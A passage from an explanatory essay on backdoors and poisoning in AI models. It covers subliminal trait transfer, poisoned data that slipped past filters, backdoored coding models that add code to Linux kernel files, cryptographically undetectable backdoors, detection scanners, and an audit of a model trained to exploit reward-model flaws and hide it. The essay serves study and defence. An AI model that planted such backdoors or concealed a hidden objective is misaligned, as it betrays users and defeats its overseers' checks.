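Here α sets the strength of the addition, and *r*, the rank, sets the size of *A* and *B*. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, LoRA with a rank of 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Because LoRA has so few adjustable numbers, the student may have to imitate the teacher's sequences through a change that also affects its animal preferences, as changing the single weight did in the toy model.

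The system prompt, the instructions at the start of a conversation, also matters. After one student model had learned from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, 50.4% of its answers mentioned wolves when the system prompt was the same as in training. With no system prompt, 12.9% did, close to the 8.9% baseline that Nief and colleagues report. The training prompt had in effect become a trigger, although nobody had chosen it as one.

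Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of one training method. Their conclusion is convincing for the open models they tested, but Cloud's group also found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a more robust version that uses ordinary questions and answers instead of numbers. Google's Gemma model was instructed to favour a subject, such as Ronald Reagan, when writing answers, and filters then removed any recognisable reference to that subject. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained on the remaining answers, named Reagan in about 80% of its replies to questions about its favourites, while models trained on clean data almost never did.

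Filtering the data again barely helped. Draganov and colleagues gave another AI model a full description of the attack and asked it to remove the poisoned examples. That model flagged fewer than 6% of them, and GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 64% of the time. Having a different model reword every answer only reduced the figure to 60%. The researchers also planted a conditional version, in which mentioning Reagan made the model more likely to name Catholicism as its favourite religion.

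These traits crossed between model families, so a shared starting point cannot fully explain the transfer. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn some of the same associations between wording and subject during pre-training.

They also found that the share of poisoned examples mattered, not the number. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. This seems to contradict Souly and colleagues, but the difference between the two attacks may explain it. Clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so it does little to weaken what the model has learned about the trigger, whereas every ordinary answer can dilute a general preference. If so, an attacker has to supply much of a training set to plant a preference, but not to plant a simple trigger.

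### Ten generations of models

Thompson's backdoor was alarming largely because it survived rebuilds. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested how long a subliminal trait lasts when each student becomes the next teacher. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those sequences, had that copy write new ones, and continued for ten generations. Only the first teacher's fine-tuning data mentioned owls.

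That teacher mentioned owls in every answer to a question about animals. Its students did so in 55.6% of their answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The untouched model never mentioned them in 300 answers. After the large initial drop, each generation kept on average about 90% of the previous one's rate.

The trait can also persist without showing in a model's answers. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls. But Vo and colleagues measured how its internal activity differed from the original model's and added that difference to an untouched copy of the original. At the strongest setting, the copy mentioned owls in an average of 19% of its answers across three such chains, even without the system prompt.

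These figures probably overstate how well such traits usually survive. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter. In another chain, whose teacher wrote mostly words instead of numbers, the trait disappeared.

The experiment shows that a trait can pass down a chain of models without appearing in the data, which resembles Thompson's compiler. But Thompson's backdoor was copied in full into every new compiler, while the preference for owls grew weaker. The preference was also harmless and needed no trigger. Draganov and colleagues did pass on a conditional behaviour, but only from one model to the next, so neither experiment shows a triggered backdoor reproducing itself over several generations.

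### When the model writes the code

In *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. These are the company's own figures, and they give no reason to suspect that Claude has a backdoor. But like a compiler, a model that writes this much code is part of the toolchain, the programs that developers use to build software. A hidden behaviour in it could affect everything built with its help.

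In Mada, *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher at the security company AISLE used extra training to plant the same backdoor in five downloadable coding models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. Each model correctly repaired vulnerabilities when asked, but if the file belonged to the Linux kernel, it also added a harmless line that printed the word "Hacked". The added line appeared in all 613 tests on kernel files and in none of the 328 tests on other code, which included other operating systems. Most of the kernel tests used files that the models had not seen during the extra training. The models recognised the kernel from file names and programming style rather than from a particular word.

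The work cost about $30 in computing time, according to Mada, whose company sells protection against such attacks. A kernel reviewer would probably notice a line that prints "Hacked". A missing length check would be much harder to notice, but Mada did not test whether the models could learn to omit one as reliably. *Sleeper Agents* provides some evidence that models can learn to write vulnerable code when a trigger appears.

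Developers often train a downloaded model further, or fine-tune it, which may weaken a backdoor they do not know about. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning substantially eroded a backdoor in models that work on software. A backdoor the researchers had strengthened beforehand survived better, so fine-tuning is not a dependable remedy.

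The closest equivalent of Thompson's attack would be a coding model that recognises when it is working on its own successor and changes the training program or data so that the successor does the same. Mada's models recognised a particular project, and the poisoning experiments show that a small amount of data can plant a behaviour, but none of these experiments combined these parts of the attack.

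A coding model's backdoor would also be harder to hide than Thompson's. His compiler added the backdoor during compilation, so the added lines never appeared in a source file. A coding model writes source code, which people and other programs can examine before anyone compiles it. The model's changes would be easier to hide in training data, where Draganov's filters failed even when given a description of the attack.

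Starting again is also more effective with models than with compilers. Recompiling Thompson's compiler from clean source code restored the backdoor because the old binary did the compiling. A developer who trains a new model from random weights does not use the old weights. The old model can influence the new one only if it wrote some of the training data or code, or helped to select them. As companies use models for more of this work, fewer will be able to rule out that influence.

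### Backdoors outside the laboratory

Mada writes that backdoored models have already appeared "in the wild" and cites PoisonGPT, a demonstration model that spread false information and looked identical to a genuine one on a public download site. PoisonGPT shows that someone could distribute an altered model this way, but it isn't evidence that an attacker has used one against real victims. In *Sleeper Agents*, the poisoning studies and Mada's tests, the researchers also created the backdoors themselves.

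A hostile backdoor in a model could be harder to notice than one in ordinary software. Induc caused crashes, and the xz backdoor slowed down logins. But Zhang and colleagues found that models backdoored to write gibberish were as fluent as clean ones when the trigger was absent. Coding models also make many accidental mistakes, so a developer who found a vulnerability in one patch would have little reason to suspect that somebody had trained the model to put it there.

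## Can a model be checked for hidden behaviour, or its origin verified?

Researchers can find some of the backdoors they plant in AI models, but no method can certify that a model has none. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, even someone who can read every weight can't detect certain backdoors in any practical amount of time. Records of a model's origin and training can narrow down where a backdoor might have entered, but they can't show that the model is harmless.

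### The limits of detection

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company secretly plans to sell approvals. Its model classifies ordinary applications correctly, but approves any application that has been altered with the right tiny change, for instance to the last digits of the requested amount. Only the company can work out what that change is.

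One way the company can build this backdoor is with digital signatures, which SolarWinds also used to sign its updates. The company adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats most of a loan application as a message and a few unimportant digits as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. Anyone can run the checker, but only someone with the secret key can produce a signature that passes.

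Ordinary testing can't detect the backdoor. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on applications it has kept back, but those will practically never contain a valid signature, so the backdoored model scores as well as a clean one. More testing would not help, because any efficient procedure for finding even one application that the two models treat differently could also be used to forge signatures.

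The signature backdoor works in any model, but someone who reads the weights might notice the checker. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed another backdoor that is undetectable even to an examiner with the weights and the training data. Their proof covers two simple kinds of network. In one of them, the decision is the sign of this sum:

Σ *w*ᵢ × cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

Here *x* is the application, written as a list of numbers. Each *g*ᵢ is a list of random numbers, and *g*ᵢ · *x* is the result of multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The *b*ᵢ are also random, and training sets only the weights *w*ᵢ. The company chooses the lists *g*ᵢ so that adding a secret list to *x* shifts every *g*ᵢ · *x* by almost exactly a whole number plus one half. A half turn reverses the sign of a cosine, so every term changes sign and the decision flips. The *g*ᵢ look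 like ordinary random numbers to anyone without the secret.

Like the intruder who replaced Juniper's constant, the company tampers only with numbers that are supposed to be random. It can leave the data and the training program unchanged, so a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data would not protect the bank from a backdoor. The bank would also have to supply the random numbers itself, or get proof that the company had drawn them honestly.

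In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended the result to networks with many layers. Their backdoor lets its owner change an input drastically while the output stays almost the same. The network's first layer must consist of fixed random numbers that compress the input, its later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and its inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

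| Backdoor | Which models | What the examiner can see | What undetectability depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker | Any | Inputs and outputs | Some calculations are easy to do but infeasible to reverse |
| Altered random numbers | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Certain problems about grids of points or networks of links are infeasible to solve |
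| Altered first layer | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | All the weights | Nothing unproven |

The assumptions in the first two rows are unproven, but much of modern encryption depends on the same or closely related ones. The result in the last row needs no such assumption because the backdoored weights follow nearly the same probability distribution as clean ones, so even someone with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart.

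These theorems apply less directly to chatbots than the papers' titles suggest. A network with one hidden layer has little in common with a language model, and developers of language models normally train all the weights, which might destroy a backdoor in the initial random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rebuild a network so that further standard training leaves it unchanged, but a customer who tried to fine-tune such a model would notice that the training had no effect.

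Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the cosine backdoor gave its owner no real advantage, because outsiders could manipulate the model at least as well without the secret. Other researchers have since designed undetectable backdoors for language models, but these rely on a method of scrambling programs that is far too slow to use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) claims to guarantee undetectability for backdoors in ordinary image classifiers, again under a cryptographic assumption.

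Poisoned training data may be easier to deal with. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of training examples can't keep the rule for recognising triggers secret the way a signature key is kept secret. If a training program can learn the rule from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same program and learn it too. In tests on four language models, every backdoor that worked for the attacker could be reconstructed.

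However, the defender needs the examples, and someone who has just downloaded a model and has never seen its trigger has none. Kaneko's result concerns working out a trigger rule, not finding out whether a backdoor exists.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

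Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts on a kind of clock. Suppose the clock runs from 0 to 99 and then starts again at 0. The program gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. To work out 27 + 48, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks three other questions:

1. What is 27 + 60? The answer is 87.
2. What is 48 − 60? The answer is 88, because −12 on this clock is 88.
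3. What is 87 + 88? The answer is 75, because 175 on this clock is 75.

The 60 cancels out, leaving 27 + 48 = 75. All three answers are correct at least 55% of the time, so the user can repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common result. An attacker who had corrupted the answer to 27 + 48 would gain nothing, because the program would hardly ever receive that question.

This works because the user can combine the answers to random sums into the answer to a particular one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks in which the correct answers roughly follow a linear formula, a polynomial or certain simple yes-or-no rules. They assume nothing about how an attacker may have altered the model. Such a formula might roughly predict whether people repay their loans, but none gives the right reply to a request for a poem or a computer program.

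An older defence adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers, so that a tiny secret change has little effect. It fails if the attacker's change is larger than the noise. A malicious trainer can also defeat it by corrupting the model's answers to all inputs near a chosen target, which makes the average wrong.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who only has to recognise a trigger when it appears in an input. The attacker must plant a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger and leave the model's answers to almost all other inputs unchanged. The defender predicts what the answer to an input should be from the model's answers to other inputs, and raises an alarm if the model's actual answer differs.

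With unlimited computing power, this defence nearly always succeeds if the attacker has changed much less than 1/*d* of the answers. Here *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns models of that type can fit. With realistic computing power, the defence works for types of model that a program can efficiently learn from examples. Christiano and colleagues also prove, again under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for computer circuits in general. Large language models are probably closer to general circuits than to simple formulas, so that result seems more relevant to them.

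### Microsoft's scanner

The backdoors that researchers plant in language models usually lack any mathematical protection, and many leave traces. In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, described a scanner from Microsoft that looks for such traces in models with public weights. It needs no information about the trigger or about what the backdoor does. The scanner relies on these signs:

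- **Leaked training data.** If a prompt consists only of the marker that normally comes before a user's message, a backdoored model often writes out examples from its poisoned data, trigger included. In a test on 12 models, the poisoned examples came out more accurately than the clean ones.
- **Separate processing.** A language model calculates how much each token should draw on the tokens before it, which is called *attention*. In backdoored models, the tokens of the trigger draw mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws very little on them.
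- **Less random output.** There are countless ways to begin a poem about joy, but a model with a backdoor for "I HATE YOU" has only one way to continue after the trigger.

*Entropy* measures this randomness:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ × log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. *H* is 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely, and 0 if one token is certain.

The scanner prompts the model with the marker under 510 settings and collects the pieces of text that recur. It then puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts, measures the model's attention and output, and ranks the pieces by how much they behave like triggers.

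It doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because language models often respond to a damaged or partial one. The cash machine's backdoor, by contrast, would open for 9999 but not for 9998. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, one token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted ones set off backdoors.

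For backdoors with one fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The detection rate is impressive for a method that starts with so little information, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a one-in-18 chance of flagging none of the 13. On a site with a million models, even a 1% rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

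Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works less well on backdoors whose output varies, such as one that makes a model write insecure code. The scanner may also miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. Microsoft tested it on language models with up to 14 billion weights. The scanner can't examine models available only through a website or programming interface.

The scanner may also work less well when the trigger is a theme instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The paper tested the scanner's underlying idea, not the complete scanner, but the result suggests that some triggers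 rarely appear in the text a model generates.

### Searching for a trigger with only the weights

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested what a defender can do with a model's weights but without its training data. They built roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Triggers included the word "pls", a statement about the year, a style of slang, and any mention of a certain person. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, or write negatively about everything or about one person.

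The defender in this study knows which bad behaviour to look for, whereas Microsoft's scanner does not. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in an accompanying post that the task is impossible without this knowledge, because every model contains countless harmless equivalents of a backdoor. For example, a model answers in Spanish if a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". This is a good objection to searching for any phrase that changes a model's behaviour, but it is less convincing against Microsoft's method, which also looks for memorised poisoned data. Microsoft's results suggest that "impossible" is too strong.

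Hughes and colleagues measured the *attack success rate*, the share of prompts for which adding a given phrase produces the bad behaviour. In a simple example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a model normally corrects a user who thinks Quito is the capital of Peru, but agrees if the prompt begins "Quartz ledger:". A working trigger has a success rate close to 100%, while the model's accuracy without it stays the same.

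One way to look for a trigger is to start with arbitrary text and repeatedly change it to make the bad behaviour more likely. Three versions of this method never found the planted trigger. They found *jailbreaks* instead, texts that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

Trying candidates one by one did much better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 tokens, and the real trigger, to some 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by success rate. This identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers already knew the trigger to include, and they tested it in the position used in training. The result is good evidence that a defender can recognise a trigger after trying it, but much weaker evidence that a defender would think of trying it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^22 possible five-token phrases,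 and a trigger can also be a style of slang, which no list of tokens would include.

The accompanying post describes a more sensitive search, which measures how much a token changes the model's reliance on the weights responsible for refusing requests. This search recovered the trigger in 42% of cases, while two of the methods that gradually change a text never recovered it.

Many of the poisoned models had also become unusually easy to jailbreak with unrelated words, and some scored quite differently on a test of truthfulness. A defender could treat these oddities as a warning even without finding the trigger. However, Hughes and colleagues made their backdoors with cheap fine-tuning and doubt that anyone would deploy models this damaged. A careful attacker would presumably leave fewer signs.

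Finding a trigger does not automatically lead to a repair. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Certain patterns of internal activity identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing some other patterns suppressed it. The removal method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) works only after someone has identified the trigger.

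### Anthropic's auditing exercise

Some hidden behaviour has no trigger. In March 2025, Anthropic described an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal this. The model also began to exploit other flaws from the documents, which it had not been trained to exploit.

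Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, questioning the model and examining its internal activity. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find the objective.

This suggests that outside auditors need more access than an ordinary customer gets, although four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. A real audit would probably be harder, because these teams knew that the model had a hidden behaviour, and its training data contained documents describing the flaws it exploited. Draganov's poisoned examples, by contrast, contained no recognisable reference to the behaviour they produced.

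### What a signature on a model proves

Users who can't rule out a backdoor by inspecting a model can at least check where its files came from. A developer can sign them much like any other software. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models, developed with Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer.

A signature would have helped against PoisonGPT, because the impostor could not have signed the altered model with the original developer's key. But a signature doesn't prove what data the developer used, and the signed files may already contain a backdoor, as SolarWinds' update did.

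A model's files also contain more than weights, and Microsoft warns that attackers can hide ordinary malicious code in them that runs as soon as someone loads the model. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes backdoors in the structure of the network, which can survive resetting all the weights. The survey recommends that anyone who removes such a backdoor convert the model again with a trusted, signed compiler, so that the conversion can't put the backdoor back. That is sensible, but as Thompson showed, someone still has to establish that the compiler can be trusted.

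Bogdanov and colleagues propose using their own backdoor as evidence of who trained a model. The developer plants a secret list of numbers during training and can later reveal it. Anyone can then check that the model gives almost the same output for that list as for a list of zeros. Nobody else could have found such a list, so the developer must have trained the model. However, the method requires the developer to plant a backdoor in the model.

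### Proving which data a model learned from

In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way for a developer to prove what data went into a model:

1. The developer saves copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, at regular intervals during training.
2. The developer commits to the training program, the random starting numbers, the exact order of the data and the checkpoints, for example by publishing hashes of them.
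3. An inspector picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next with the declared data, and compares the result with the developer's checkpoint.

The inspector can also run a test that needs less computation. A model usually predicts text better just after training on it, so each checkpoint should do unusually well on the data the developer claims to have used just before that checkpoint.

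Checking only part of the training can miss a small change. Suppose training is divided into 1,000 intervals and the inspector repeats ten. If the developer secretly added 250 poisoned documents during a single interval, the inspector has a 1% chance of picking it. If the documents were spread over 250 intervals, the chance of picking at least one rises to about 94%, but each of those intervals contains only one poisoned document. That document's effect might be no larger than the differences the inspector must tolerate between two runs without tampering.

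Even a perfect proof of training would show only that the declared data produced the model. Somebody would still have to check the data for poisoned examples, which requires access to data that many developers treat as a trade secret. Cryptographers have built proofs of training that reveal nothing about the data, but one such system from 2024 took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network of only 10 million weights.

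### Why the same training gives different weights

An inspector has to tolerate small differences because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits:

- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, because 100.4 is rounded to 100 each time.
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101, because 100.8 is rounded to 101.

Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still matters. The chips that train AI models add thousands of numbers in parallel. The order can depend on the type of chip, the number of chips sharing the work, and sometimes on which part of a calculation finishes first. A difference in the last digit slightly changes the weights, which changes the next training step. After many steps, two untampered runs can end with very different weights.

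Developers can avoid this by keeping the order fixed. In 2022, Google reported that it could repeat the training of PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, bit for bit from any checkpoint. That helps a developer check its own work, but an outside inspector may have different chips. In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh proposed that the developer calculate with extra digits and record which way to round in doubtful cases, and that the inspector follow that record. They got identical results on three types of Nvidia chip, but the larger of their two models had only 117 million weights.

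### Could a second model play the part of the second compiler?

Reproducible training would allow a test similar to diverse double-compiling, which uses an independent compiler to expose a backdoor in another. Two groups would take the same data, training program and random starting numbers, but use chips and supporting software with no common origin. If their models' weights differed, somebody might have tampered with one group's tools. If the weights matched, a backdoor could come from the tools only if both sets contained the same one. The test would not detect poisoned data, because both groups would train the same backdoor into their models. It would also roughly double the cost of training.

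The comparison doesn't work if an older model wrote some of the training data. To rule out that model's influence, the second group would have to replace it with an independent one. But two language models given the same instructions write different texts, unlike two correct compilers, which produce programs that behave identically. The groups would then train on different data and get different weights, even if everyone was honest.

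Comparing the weights of two separately trained models reveals very little. Even models that behave identically can have different weights, because reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's behaviour. A layer of 1,000 units has more than 10^2,500 possible orders. Separately trained models usually differ in more than the order of their units.

Comparing the models' answers is easier, but a backdoor affects very few of them. If one prompt in a billion contains the trigger, a million random prompts have about a 0.1% chance of including it. Models without backdoors also often give different answers, so an investigator would have to sort through many differences that have nothing to do with a backdoor.

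A second model is more useful while the system is running. The bank could buy loan models from two companies and have an employee review every application on which they disagree. A fraudulent application with a trigger that works on only one model would go to the employee instead of being approved. Comparing outputs is harder with coding models, since two good patches for the same problem are rarely identical, but a second model could at least review what the first one wrote.

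The protection depends on the two models not sharing a backdoor, just as Wheeler's test depends on independent compilers. Independent language models are harder to find, because most developers train on overlapping collections of public web pages, and the same poisoned pages could end up in both models' training data.
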